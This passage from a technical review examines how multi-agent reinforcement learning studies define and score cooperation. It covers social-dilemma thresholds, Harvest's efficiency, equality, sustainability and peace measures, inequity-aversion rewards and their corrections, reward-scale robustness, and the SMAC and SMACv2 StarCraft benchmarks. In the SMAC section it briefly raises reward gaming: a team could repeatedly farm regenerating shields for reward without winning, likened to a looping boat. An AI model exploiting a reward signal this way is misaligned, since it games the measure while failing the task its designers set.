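| | Against L | Against M | Against H |
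|---|---|---|---|
| **L** | 20 | 18 | 6 |
| **M** | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| **H** | 26 | 20 | 10 |

If the researcher sets both thresholds at 10 shots per 100 steps, L and M are cooperators, and R is the average of their four returns against each other, (20 + 18 + 12 + 12) ÷ 4 = 15.5. If the researcher lowers both thresholds to 5, M becomes a defector. R is then L's return against another L, which is 20, and T is the average of what M and H collect against L, (12 + 26) ÷ 2 = 19.

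| Threshold | Label for M | R | P | S | T | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cooperator | 15.5 | 10 | 5 | 23 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 5 | Defector | 20 | 11.5 | 12 | 19 | Not a social dilemma |

M and the others play exactly as before, but with the lower threshold there is neither greed (19 is less than 20) nor fear (11.5 is less than 12), so the game is no longer a social dilemma. If the researcher instead sets α_c at 5 and α_d at 10, M has no label, the payoffs come only from L and H, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

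The example also assumes that each policy has a single level of aggressiveness. A policy that fires only when fired upon would look peaceful when paired with L and aggressive when paired with H, so its label would depend on which partner the researcher chose.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues applied their definition to two games. In *Gathering*, two players collect apples worth one point each, and every apple reappears after a delay. Hitting the other player twice with a beam removes that player from the game for a set time. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues counted firing as defection and measured it as the number of shots relative to the time both players were in the game. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more when apples were scarce or removal lasted longer.

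In *Wolfpack*, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Defection means hunting alone, and its score is two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture. The score is 0 if both are always present and 1 if only one ever is.

Cooperation therefore meant leaving the other player alone in Gathering and staying close to it in Wolfpack. Two Gathering agents that ignored each other would count as perfectly cooperative, since neither would ever fire. Norman would presumably not have called these agents cooperators, just as he would not have used the word for his two house painters.

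This difference matters for the paper's best-known result. Leibo and colleagues compared agents with smaller and larger neural networks and found that larger networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. On this account, the larger networks in both games learned more of the behaviour that depends on what the other agent is doing, which counted as defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. Someone who had run only Gathering might have concluded that more capable agents are less cooperative.

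The two measures sometimes agreed. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games, and agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less in both. The networks were tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units each by default, so the experiment is better evidence about the measures than about today's agents.

To calculate R, P, S and T, Leibo and colleagues sorted policies by their training conditions rather than by a numerical threshold. For Gathering, cooperators came from training runs with plentiful apples and short removals, and defectors from runs with scarce apples and long removals. For Wolfpack, they sorted policies by the capture radius and group bonus used in training. Most of the Gathering settings that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, while Wolfpack produced all three kinds of game. Choosing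 policies from opposite extremes avoids the problem of M, but it also means that a Gathering "cooperator" was trained with little reason to compete, which is weak evidence that it would hold back when it could gain by defecting.

### How to read a Schelling diagram

Four payoffs aren't enough to describe a game with more than two players, because a player's return depends on how many of the others cooperate. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots this return against the number of other players who cooperate. One curve shows the return for a player who cooperates, and a second shows the return for a player who defects.

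In a hypothetical four-player game, a cooperator gets 1 point plus 2 for every other cooperator, and a defector gets 2 points plus 2 for every cooperator. As the number of other cooperators rises from zero to three, the cooperators' curve rises from 1 to 7 and the defectors' curve from 2 to 8. The defectors' curve is always one point higher, so each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do. Everyone defecting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing only their own choice. It gives each player 2 points, whereas each would get 7 if everyone cooperated. The gap between the curves at the left-hand end, where no one else cooperates, corresponds to fear, and the gap at the right-hand end, where everyone else cooperates, corresponds to greed. In games where the curves cross, the better choice depends on how many others cooperate.

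Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, drew such diagrams for a game in which agents pick apples and can "tag" each other with a beam. Each player chose between a policy that tags and one that does not. Late in training, tagging gave a higher return however many others refrained, so the equilibrium was for everyone to tag. A third curve showed that the average return of all players peaked when seven did not tag and the rest did. If firing the beam counts as defection, as in Gathering, then a group without taggers is the most cooperative one possible, but its average return was lower than that of the mixed group.

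### Harvest and its four group measures

In the game researchers now usually call *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. At each step, an empty spot has a 10 percent chance of growing a new apple if more than four apples are close by, 5 percent with three or four, 1 percent with one or two, and zero with none. An area picked clean therefore stays bare until the episode ends. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group gains if enough apples stay on the ground.

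Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can adequately track a group with such mixed incentives, so they introduce four measures. In the formulas below, N agents play for K steps, Rᵢ is agent i's total reward, and tᵢ is the average step at which agent i receives a reward. Each measure is an average over episodes.

- **Efficiency** = (Σᵢ Rᵢ) ÷ K, the group's reward per step.
- **Equality** = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) ÷ (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ), which is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
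- **Sustainability** = (Σᵢ tᵢ) ÷ N, the average time at which agents collect their rewards.
- **Peace** = (NK − steps that agents spend tagged out) ÷ K, the average number of agents in play.

Even here, the words and formulas don't quite match. The paper describes efficiency as an average over players, but the formula divides by the length of the episode. If 12 agents collect 2,400 apples in 1,000 steps, efficiency is 200 by the description and 2.4 by the formula. The mismatch is larger for sustainability, because the formula doesn't include how many apples are left. An agent that picks only one apple, at step 500, scores the same as an agent that picks a hundred spread evenly over 1,000 steps.

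When no return is negative, the lowest equality score this formula can give depends on the size of the group. With two agents, returns of 10 and 0 give 1 − 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5, although the same returns scored zero on the parcel robots' equality measure. If one of 12 agents takes everything, the score is 1/12.

The measures moved in different directions during training. At first the agents moved at random, apples stayed plentiful and efficiency was high. The agents soon learned not to use the beam, and peace rose. After about 900 episodes, they picked apples so well that they stripped the map roughly halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they acted at random. From around episode 1,500, they learned to tag each other when apples ran short, and later even when apples were abundant. Peace then fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability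 recovered to slightly above their original levels.

The apples recovered because each hit removed the tagged agent for 25 steps, leaving fewer agents to eat them. In a separate run, Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam. Peace was then at its maximum because no agent could be tagged, but the agents frequently exhausted the apples before the episode ended, and sustainability was considerably lower. *Gossip Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that sustainability in Harvest comes from excluding competitors, not from voluntary restraint.

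Exclusion can also make a group unequal. When only one of twelve agents could tag, it took over a small territory, kept the apples there healthy and earned more than the others, who mostly stripped the rest of the map. On maps where walls made a territory easy to defend, inequality rose even though every agent could tag. Treating "sustainability" as a sign of cooperation would count these groups as cooperative, even though the resource survived because some agents kept others away from it.

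### The measures in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use these measures, now often with language models. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, reports efficiency, equality and sustainability for groups of ten agents in Gathering and in Cleanup, a game where apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. A language model writes a program that controls all ten agents, then revises it based on their results. In Cleanup, giving Gemini 3.1 Pro all four measures as well as the average reward raised efficiency from 1.79 to 2.75. Gallego's explanation is that too few cleaners and too many can produce the same reward, and the extra measures distinguish the two mistakes. The measures can therefore help diagnose a program's mistakes even if none of them is a good definition of cooperation.

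The same experiments show that a measure can mislead when it is used in another game. In Gathering, a simple Q-learning baseline had the highest sustainability score (508.2) but the lowest efficiency (0.77). The best language-model program scored 502.7 on sustainability and 4.59 on efficiency. Apples in Gathering return on a fixed timer, so agents can't exhaust them by picking too fast. The sustainability score there measures only when agents collected apples, not whether they conserved them.

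The equality metric works poorly in Gallego's version of Cleanup because agents lose a point when they clean, so some returns are negative. If two agents end with 3 and −2, the formula gives 1 − 10 ÷ 4 = −1.5, and Gallego reports several equality scores below zero. If they end with −3 and −1, it gives 1.25, which is above the score of 1 for perfect equality.

*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) describes a prompt-optimization method that could lead to a Cleanup group in which everyone cleaned and nobody ate. That group had a perfect equality score of 1.00 and an efficiency of −2.87. The paper also compares programs optimized for efficiency with programs optimized for the return of the worst-off agent. With Gemini, their efficiencies were almost identical, at 3.20 and 3.16, but their equality scores were 0.55 and 0.98, so reporting only efficiency would have hidden nearly all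 of the difference.

Gallego points out that cooperation changes meaning again in these experiments because one program controls every agent. No agent is free to pursue its own interest, so the task becomes joint scheduling. The environment is still a standard social dilemma benchmark, but the conflict that made it a dilemma is missing. Boutilier would have described the cooperation in these experiments as coordination among agents with identical interests.

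Other recent papers choose among the measures. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) first define total reward as their measure of cooperation. Their experiments change the size of the rewards during training, which makes totals hard to compare, so they switch to a different measure for each game. For Harvest they use sustainability and report the other three measures in an appendix. The switch is sensible, but when they call one method slightly "more cooperative" than another in Harvest, they mean its agents collected apples later on average.

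A measure can also fail to distinguish the methods being compared. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports high equality in Harvest for every method it tests, and suggests that equality may be easy to achieve there. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) instead plots individual returns and α-fairness, a family of formulas that can give more weight to agents with low returns.

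The dilemma conditions are also still in use. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) applies a many-player version of them, with Schelling curves, to define the dilemmas in a benchmark for language models. Its Harvest variant has hidden rules about which apples give the most reward and regrow fastest. Claude Opus 5.5 earned the highest average return of the eight models tested, but every team, including the all-Opus team, eventually exhausted the apples. A ranking by return would have put the all-Opus team first without showing that it had run out of apples.

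### The case for thresholds

Even an arbitrary threshold makes a claim about cooperation testable. Once a researcher has said which policies cooperate and which defect, others can measure the payoffs and check whether they satisfy the inequalities that define a social dilemma, instead of judging the game by its story.

In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) ran this test on a Stag Hunt played on a small grid. Two agents that reach the stag together get 25 points each, an agent that reaches it alone loses a point, and a plant is worth 2 points. In three versions of the game, ordinary training produced agents that almost always went for the plants, and Yasir and colleagues used these agents as defectors. To get cooperators, they first trained agents without any reward for plants and then put the reward back.

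The measured payoffs satisfied the inequalities in all three versions. In one version, they were about 10.8 for R, 1.9 for both P and T, and 0.5 for S, which satisfies the inequalities through fear alone, as a Stag Hunt should. The rewards did not guarantee this result, since R came out far below 25, and Yasir and colleagues stress that a game built this way need not turn out to be a dilemma.

The advantage disappears if researchers reuse the label without repeating the test. Altmann and colleagues cite the 2017 experiments as evidence that Harvest and another game, Coin, have the incentives of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but those experiments covered only Gathering and Wolfpack. Altmann and colleagues also give their own argument in an appendix, and for Coin they derive the payoffs from the rules, assuming that an agent picks up a coin at every step. This derivation is a useful check on the rules,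 but it doesn't show how trained policies fare against each other.

A threshold also makes disagreement more precise. Someone who thinks that firing in self-defence shouldn't count as defection can propose another metric, apply it to the same recordings and see which labels change. This is harder when a study creates its cooperators by telling a language model to cooperate, because the definition then depends on how the model interprets the word.

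A researcher who has measured the returns for every pair of policies can test how much the arbitrary choice of threshold matters by recalculating R, P, S and T for a range of thresholds, without more training. In the invented example, this would show that the dilemma depends on how M is labelled. If the inequalities hold across the range, the exact threshold matters little, but the researcher still has to explain why firing a beam, or hunting alone, is the right behaviour to measure.

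## Fairness written into the reward

Harvest's equality score describes a group after training. A researcher can also put equality into the reward, so that it shapes what the agents learn. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues did this in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) to study how groups cooperate in social dilemmas. They noted that economists, psychologists and political philosophers all explain such cooperation partly by norms of fairness. To build such a norm into agents, they used a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games played for money.

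### A penalty for having less and a penalty for having more

The formula replaces an agent's reward rᵢ with a modified reward Uᵢ. In a group of N agents, with both sums running over the other agents j:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − (α ÷ (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − (β ÷ (N − 1)) Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The α term subtracts a multiple of the total amount by which other agents are ahead of agent i, and the β term does the same for the agents that are behind. Hughes and colleagues liken the α penalty to envy and the β penalty to guilt, and call the whole preference *inequity aversion*. Fehr and Schmidt expected α to be larger than β, because most people mind being behind more than being ahead. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α at 5 and β at 0.05.

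Fehr and Schmidt's formula suits games in which everyone is paid at once. In a long game, two agents rarely pick an apple on the same step, so comparing their rewards step by step would produce penalties almost at random. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running total that fades over time:

eᵢ(t) = γλ eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting between 0 and 1 that makes old rewards fade faster. The penalties are based on comparing these running totals, and every agent can see every other agent's total.

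### Results in Cleanup and Harvest

In *Cleanup*, five agents collect apples worth one point each. The apples grow in a field, but waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map and slows their growth. Above a certain level of waste, no apples grow. Every episode starts above that level, so none grow until an agent cleans the river. Cleaning earns nothing and keeps the cleaner away from the field. Agents can also fine each other, which takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target. In this study, Harvest had the same fines in place of the tagging beam.

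Agents with ordinary rewards did badly in both games. In Cleanup, when all five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them cleaned regularly and the group's total return was high. The envy penalty made no such difference there. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little and envy helped much more. A single envious agent among the five was enough, because it fined the agents that picked too many apples. But each fine took 51 points from the group, the value of 51 apples, and the group lost much of its gain this way. The improvement was therefore larger when measured by apples collected than by total reward.

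Hughes and colleagues also tested delayed penalties, and the benefit disappeared. They argue that the damage from stripping the map comes much later, while the culprit's lead over the others shows immediately, so the penalty works as an early warning. The results are therefore good evidence that a well-timed penalty helps agents learn, but weaker evidence that the agents had acquired a norm of fairness.

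In a smaller test modelled on laboratory games with people, two agents were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that removed all the apples its neighbour had not yet collected, but it gained nothing by doing so. Agents with ordinary rewards left the button alone, but envious agents pressed it. This brought the two agents' returns closer together and left neither better off.

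### From fairness to equal recent reward

People judging whether a division is fair may ask who did the work, who needed more, what the parties had agreed, or whether each had the same chance to earn. The formula includes none of these factors. Hughes and colleagues followed Fehr and Schmidt in treating fairness as equality of payoff, which became equality of *recent* reward when they added the fading totals.

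The second change makes the penalties depend mostly on recent rewards. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.9, an apple counts for only about a tenth of its value after 20 steps, while an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Suppose agent A cleans the river for 100 steps while agent B picks an apple on every step, and then they swap. By the seventh step after the swap, A's running total is about 5.1 and B's is about 4.1. A now gets the guilt penalty and B the envy penalty, although B has eaten a hundred apples and A seven. Most people would call taking turns fair, but here A is penalized for being ahead while it is still owed apples.

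Researchers also use equality as a measure of fairness when they report results. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained four agents that could give part of their reward to others whose actions had helped them. In the Cleanup run they describe, one agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing from the game itself, and gifts from the three collectors narrowed the gap between its reward and theirs. They measure fairness with the Gini-based equality formula and report 0.802, compared with 0.496 for agents trained to maximize the group's total reward.

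The gifts seem fairer than leaving the cleaner with nothing, but they hardly affect the score. By the same formula, three collectors with equal rewards and a cleaner with nothing would score 0.75. Two agents with equal rewards and two with nothing would score 0.5, close to the figure for the comparison group, where only two agents earned anything. The score also doesn't measure who cleaned. Guo and colleagues, who gave a version of Cleanup to language models, had to look at the total amount of cleaning to tell agents that specialized in harvesting from free-riders.

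*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* defines fairness outright as a motive to avoid unequal rewards. It replaces the fading totals with expected future returns, partly because judging by past outcomes works poorly in games with a lot of chance. For two agents, its formula is:

u = (α r_self^ρ + (1 − α) r_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In this formula, α is the weight on the agent's own reward, and ρ controls how much inequality matters. The agent is indifferent to inequality when ρ = 1, not when ρ = 0 as the text states. With α at one half and ρ at 1, rewards of 9 and 1 are worth 5, the same as rewards of 5 and 5. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes a geometric mean, and the unequal pair is worth only 3. An engineer who followed the text and set ρ near 0 to switch fairness off would get an agent that still penalizes inequality substantially.

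### Two robots of unequal strength

Equal reward is a reasonable stand-in for fairness when agents are identical, because a lasting gap between them then comes from luck or their behavior. It works less well when agents differ in ability.

Suppose parcel robot A can carry three parcels per trip and robot B only one. Each robot has time for one trip per round and earns a point for every parcel it delivers itself. The table applies the inequity-aversion formula with α at 5 and β at 0.05, and assumes that A always tries to deliver. It compares the rewards of a single round, because running totals would only make the gaps larger.

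| What B does | Parcels (A, B) | A's modified reward | B's modified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers its parcel | 3, 1 | 3 − 0.05 × 2 = 2.9 | 1 − 5 × 2 = −9 |
| Stays in the side bay | 3, 0 | 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.85 | 0 − 5 × 3 = −15 |
| Parks in the doorway | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

B gets its highest reward by blocking the doorway, the only choice that delivers nothing to anyone. Delivering leaves B nine points worse off because it can never catch up with A. Delivering would give B a higher reward than blocking only if α were below 0.5.

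The guilt penalty is too weak to affect A. If A carried one parcel instead of three, its penalty would fall by 0.1 points, but it would lose two points of reward. With β above 1, A would gain by cutting back. The two robots would then be equal, but they would deliver two parcels in total instead of four. So a strong envy penalty gives the weaker robot a reason to obstruct the stronger one, and a strong guilt penalty gives the stronger robot a reason to slow down, which a designer who asked for fairness probably didn't intend.

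Hughes and colleagues anticipated part of this, warning that a designer must choose the mix of envious and guilty agents carefully, particularly when outcomes are asymmetric.

### Comparing each agent with its own best

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fairness over Equality* that inequity aversion treats a difference in reward as a difference in cooperativeness. When agents are unequal, two that behave identically can earn different amounts, and the one that earns less may then gain by defecting.

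They illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence he gets. If the first-time offender cooperates and the repeat offender betrays him, the first-time offender gets three years and the repeat offender gets five. Judging by the sentences alone, the betrayer seems to have been treated unfairly.

The correction places each agent on its own scale before comparing it with others:

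êᵢ = (eᵢ − eᵢ,min) ÷ (eᵢ,max − eᵢ,min)

The minimum and maximum are the agent's lowest and highest running totals so far. In the prisoners' case, the betrayed man now scores 0 and the betrayer 1, which are the worst and best results each could get. For the parcel robots, if A's scale runs from 0 to 3 and B's from 0 to 1, both score 1 when both deliver, so the penalties disappear and B keeps its one point. Blocking the doorway still gives B 0, and staying in the side bay gives it −5, so B now does best by delivering its parcel.

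Demir and colleagues also multiplied α and β by a separate weight for each agent, so that agents with more influence on the environment face larger penalties, much as a progressive tax takes a larger share from people who earn more. They removed the assumption that every agent can see every running total. Instead, each agent reads the totals of the agents in view and gets older information about the rest from those agents.

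Demir and colleagues tested the corrected version in Harvest and in *Coins*, a game for two agents. In Coins, an agent earns points for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses points. In the unequal version, one agent earned 0.5 points per coin and lost 1 when its partner took a coin of its colour, while the other earned 1.5 and lost 3. Harvest had ten agents, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. The researchers ran ten trials of each method and compared the learning curves.

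In Coins, agents without a fairness term took every coin they could and averaged a reward of about zero. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation but worked poorly for the high earner. With the corrected version, both agents learned to take only their own coins.

In Harvest, the original penalties made the low earners stop moving. The high earners had the apples to themselves and scored well on sustainability. Demir and colleagues attribute the stopping to the heavy punishment for falling behind. But standing still is not obviously the best response to the formula, since every apple a low earner picks slightly narrows the gap. Perhaps a large penalty that the agents could do little about obscured the small reward from their own apples.

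They also tested *social value orientation*, a method that penalizes an agent when the ratio of others' rewards to its own departs from a target, in this case equality. Low and high earners fired their beams equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that the low earners were aiming at the high earners, which narrows the gap in rewards, as blocking the doorway does. The corrected version of this method removed the difference in time out of the game.

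The agents' actions could also have different effects. When half the agents in Harvest had a wider beam, inequity aversion raised returns above those of ordinary learners but widened the gap between the agents with the wider beam and the rest. The corrected version of inequity aversion closed this gap and made the game more peaceful.

The diagnosis is convincing because the experiments reproduced the perverse incentive that the formula predicts. It is harder to tell which part of the remedy worked, since the corrected version made all three changes at once. Demir and colleagues also set the agents' weights by hand. For inequity aversion in Coins, the high earner's weight was 12 and the low earner's was 4, so anyone using the method elsewhere would first have to decide how much larger the stronger agent's weight should be.

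The correction also redefines fairness as all agents being equally close to their own best results so far. If A had always blocked B, B's best result would be very low, and B could score near 1 while delivering almost nothing. The formula can't distinguish a weak robot from one that was always blocked.

### The same dilemma in different units

If the warehouse starts awarding ten points per parcel instead of one, the robots don't need a different idea of cooperation, but the formulas meant to sustain cooperation may stop working, as Altmann and colleagues found when they changed the size of the rewards during training.

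Altmann and colleagues studied methods in which agents reward or penalize each other. In one method, MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they used, each agent receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator −3. With a token worth 1, each agent gains two points when both cooperate. When only one cooperates, the cooperator gains one point and the defector loses one. The table shows the resulting payoffs before and after all the original ones are multiplied by ten.

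| Player's choice | Original payoffs | Payoffs times ten |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with a cooperator | −1 + 2 = 1 | −10 + 2 = −8 |
| Defect against a cooperator | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| Cooperate with a defector | −3 + 1 = −2 | −30 + 1 = −29 |
| Defect against a defector | −2 | −20 |

With the original payoffs, a player does better by cooperating with a cooperator and loses nothing by cooperating with a defector. After the change, defecting is better in both cases. Without the token, the payoffs are still in the same order, so the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the token is now too small to outweigh the differences between them. Adding a constant to every payoff would do no harm here, because it would leave those differences unchanged.

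Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times for 4,000 rounds of training in this game, in Coin with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. They changed the rewards in four ways: a steady rise to five times their original size, a decay to about 2 percent of it, a jump to ten times with further steps upward, and a fading oscillation with a small shift. With unchanged rewards, MATE was among the most cooperative methods in both versions of Coin and in Harvest. Under changing rewards, its cooperation held up only in Harvest with the steady rise and fell considerably everywhere else, sometimes below that of agents with no incentives. LIO, a method in which agents learn what incentives to give each other, withstood the changes in four-agent Coin but deteriorated in the other games.

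Inequity aversion also did poorly, but probably for a different reason. Both of its penalties grow in proportion to the rewards, so scaling all the rewards by the same factor should not change an agent's preferences. Altmann and colleagues used the 2018 values of α and β, which don't remove the temptation to defect even at the original scale. Exploiting a cooperator yields 0 − 0.05 × 3 = −0.15, which is still better than −1 for mutual cooperation. To reverse that order, β would have to exceed one third. The large α had worked in Harvest because envious agents there could fine the others, but the Prisoner's Dilemma has no fines.

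Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, has no fixed incentive value. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected announces its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the announced one, and DRIVE adds this difference to the announcer's reward and subtracts it from the neighbour's. If one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma keeps exploiting the other, the exchange swaps their payoffs, so defection gives no advantage at any reward scale. In the experiments, DRIVE kept its level of cooperation under three of the four changes. Under the oscillation, cooperation dipped when the rewards came close to zero, then recovered.

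DRIVE depends on agents reporting truthfully, and a defector that never announces its reward escapes the penalty. It also compares raw rewards, as inequity aversion does. Every change in the experiments applied to all agents alike. Suppose the strong parcel robot announces its 3 points, and the weak one, whose average is 1, announces nothing. The weak robot replies with 1 − 3 = −2, which leaves the strong robot with 1 point and the weak one with 3, although both delivered all they could.

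The correction for unequal ability has the opposite weakness. On Demir and colleagues' scale, the gap between two agents is never more than 1, whatever the units. If each parcel earns ten points, A's trip is worth 30, but with α at 5 the largest envy penalty is still 5. The fairness term therefore gets weaker relative to the rewards as they grow, which did not happen with the original formula. Demir and colleagues kept the reward scale fixed during training, so their experiments don't show how much this matters, but running their agents under Altmann and colleagues' four reward changes would.

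## Winning as the measure of teamwork in the StarCraft benchmark

Agents that share a reward have no inequality to penalize, but they can still fail as a team because each may know too little about what the others have seen and are about to do. Perhaps the most popular test of how well learning agents handle this problem is a set of small battles in the computer game StarCraft II, scored by the share of battles the agents win.

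### One agent per soldier

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced the SMAC benchmark to give researchers a common test. Many had been testing their algorithms on their own toy problems, which made progress hard to measure. A full game of StarCraft II involves gathering resources and building an army, but SMAC keeps only the fighting. A separate agent controls each soldier, or *unit*, on one side, and the game's scripted AI controls the other.

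Each unit sees only a circle of the map around itself. It can move in four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy within a smaller circle, but it can't send messages. It can't tell a distant teammate from a dead one, because neither shows up in its view.

The 14 scenarios have different armies and terrain, and each is meant to require particular fighting techniques. In focus fire, units attack the same enemy until it dies, then move to the next, ideally without wasting shots on an enemy that is already dying. In kiting, a unit gets enemies to chase it while staying far enough ahead to take little damage. In *corridor*, six units have to block a narrow passage together to hold off 24 enemies. Samvelyan and colleagues wanted the scenarios to show "how well independent agents are able to learn coordination".

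All the agents receive the same reward, which by default is based on the damage they do and the enemies they kill, plus a bonus for victory. The score is the win rate, the percentage of test battles in which the agents destroy the whole enemy army within a time limit. Running out of time counts as a defeat.

A team's reward can be high even when its win rate is low. Some enemies have shields that grow back when nobody is hitting them. If damage to shields counts towards the reward, a team could in principle keep earning reward by pausing and then shooting again, much like the boat in the lagoon. This would show up in the win rate, because the battle would run out of time before the team won.

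The win rate doesn't record focus fire, kiting or any other technique, so it measures coordination only if a team can't win without it. To check this, Samvelyan and colleagues programmed a team that always attacked the nearest enemy together. It did relatively poorly, so winning takes more than crude focus fire, but this doesn't show that the units have to respond to one another.

### Acting on a partial view

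SMAC's formal model is the Dec-POMDP, the shared-reward model from Amato's introduction to the field. Much of its difficulty comes from what agents can't see. Suppose parcel robot A sees a spill in aisle 3. Once the spill is out of view, A has to remember it. Robot B has never seen the spill, but it sees A leave the aisle still carrying a parcel and could infer that the way is blocked. The reward depends on what both robots do, but each must choose its actions based only on what it has seen and done itself.

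An ideal agent would track the likely state of the world and what its teammates know and will do. That calculation is usually infeasible, so researchers often give each agent a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. The algorithm may use every agent's observations during training, but in the test battles each agent has only its own.

A scenario can fit this model without being difficult in the way the model allows. If the spill is in the same place every morning, both robots can learn a route around it. Samvelyan and colleagues found that the need for memory varied between scenarios in their own benchmark, which include two kinds of unit: stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and zealots, which fight at close quarters. Agents did not need memory on 3s5z, where each side has three stalkers and five zealots, but it was crucial on 3s_vs_5z,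 where three stalkers have to kite five zealots.

### Fighting by the clock

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Moalla and colleagues (2022) tested how much the agents needed to see. If a battle always starts the same way and every action has the same effect each time, a perfect plan can be a list of orders, such as "at step 12, unit 3 shoots enemy 5". They therefore trained policies that received only the agent's number and the time step, and compared them with policies that also received the usual observations.

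Ellis and colleagues used two of the strongest algorithms on SMAC, MAPPO and QMIX. They trained the clock-only version of QMIX only on the maps that clock-only MAPPO had not completely solved. They averaged each win rate over three training runs, plotted the rates as curves and described them in words. The table summarizes those descriptions.

| Scenario | Armies | Clock-only policies |
|---|---|---|
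| 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z, bane_vs_bane | The same on both sides | MAPPO's win rate was indistinguishable from its rate with full observations |
| 8m_vs_9m, 27m_vs_30m | 8 marines against 9, and 27 against 30 | High win rates, but well below those with full observations |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 colossi against 64 zerglings | MAPPO learned nothing, QMIX did well |
| MMM2 | 10 mixed units against 12 | QMIX did well |
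| 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor | Agents outnumbered, by 6 to 24 in *corridor* | Neither algorithm learned a good policy |

Overall, the clock-only policies did significantly worse than the policies that could observe the battle. Surprisingly, they still won some games, and on the easy maps they did just as well.

The clock-only policies still had some information about where enemies were. At every step, SMAC gives each agent a list of its legal actions, and attacking an enemy is legal only when that enemy is in range. Ellis and colleagues let the clock-only policies keep this list, so a unit could follow an order such as "shoot enemy 5 if possible, otherwise walk east".

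The time step can also replace memory. Samvelyan and colleagues had found memory crucial on the kiting map 3s_vs_5z, yet it is not among the four maps where the clock-only policies failed. If the chase unfolds in nearly the same way every time, the units are in roughly the same places at step 60 of each game, and a policy can act on the step number without remembering earlier steps.

In another experiment, Ellis and colleagues took QMIX teams that won almost every battle and trained a second network to predict each team's estimate of its future reward at each step. Even with every feature of the battle hidden, the error was only 5 to 10 percent of the average prediction for most of an episode, including on some maps where the clock-only policies had failed. But when a team nearly always wins in about the same time, someone can guess how much reward remains without being able to win the battle.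 The result is therefore stronger evidence that the battles were repetitive than that they were easy to win without observing them.

A clock-only team may well win by focus fire, in which several units shoot at the same enemy. The algorithm finds a sequence of actions that does this during training, and the units repeat it in battle. This meets Malone and Crowston's definition of coordination because the dependencies between the units' actions are managed, but the training algorithm managed them before the battle began. If one unit wandered off, its teammates would mostly keep following the same orders. Their victory is therefore poor evidence that agents can coordinate under uncertainty, because the map had very little uncertainty.

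### What SMACv2 changed

SMACv2 makes the battles less predictable. Before each battle, the program randomly picks unit types from the three available for each of the game's three races. It also places the units at random, either with the enemy army mirroring the agents' positions or with the agents in the middle and the enemies along the diagonals. Units have the same sight and attack ranges as in the real game, whereas the original benchmark gave every unit identical ranges.

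The clock-only method failed to learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map. Agents with full observations won roughly half their battles when the armies were equal, but very few when outnumbered, especially with 20 units against 23.

A SMACv2 team has to observe the battlefield, but a unit may still not need to know what its teammates have seen. In both SMAC and SMACv2, a unit sees further than it can shoot, and in SMAC the two armies start close together, so most of what it needs to know is in view. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder variant in which only the first unit to spot an enemy is certain to see it from then on. Every other unit sees that enemy with probability p, decided by a single random draw that holds for the rest of the battle. They also removed the list of legal actions, because it had hidden the difference between agents with more and less information.

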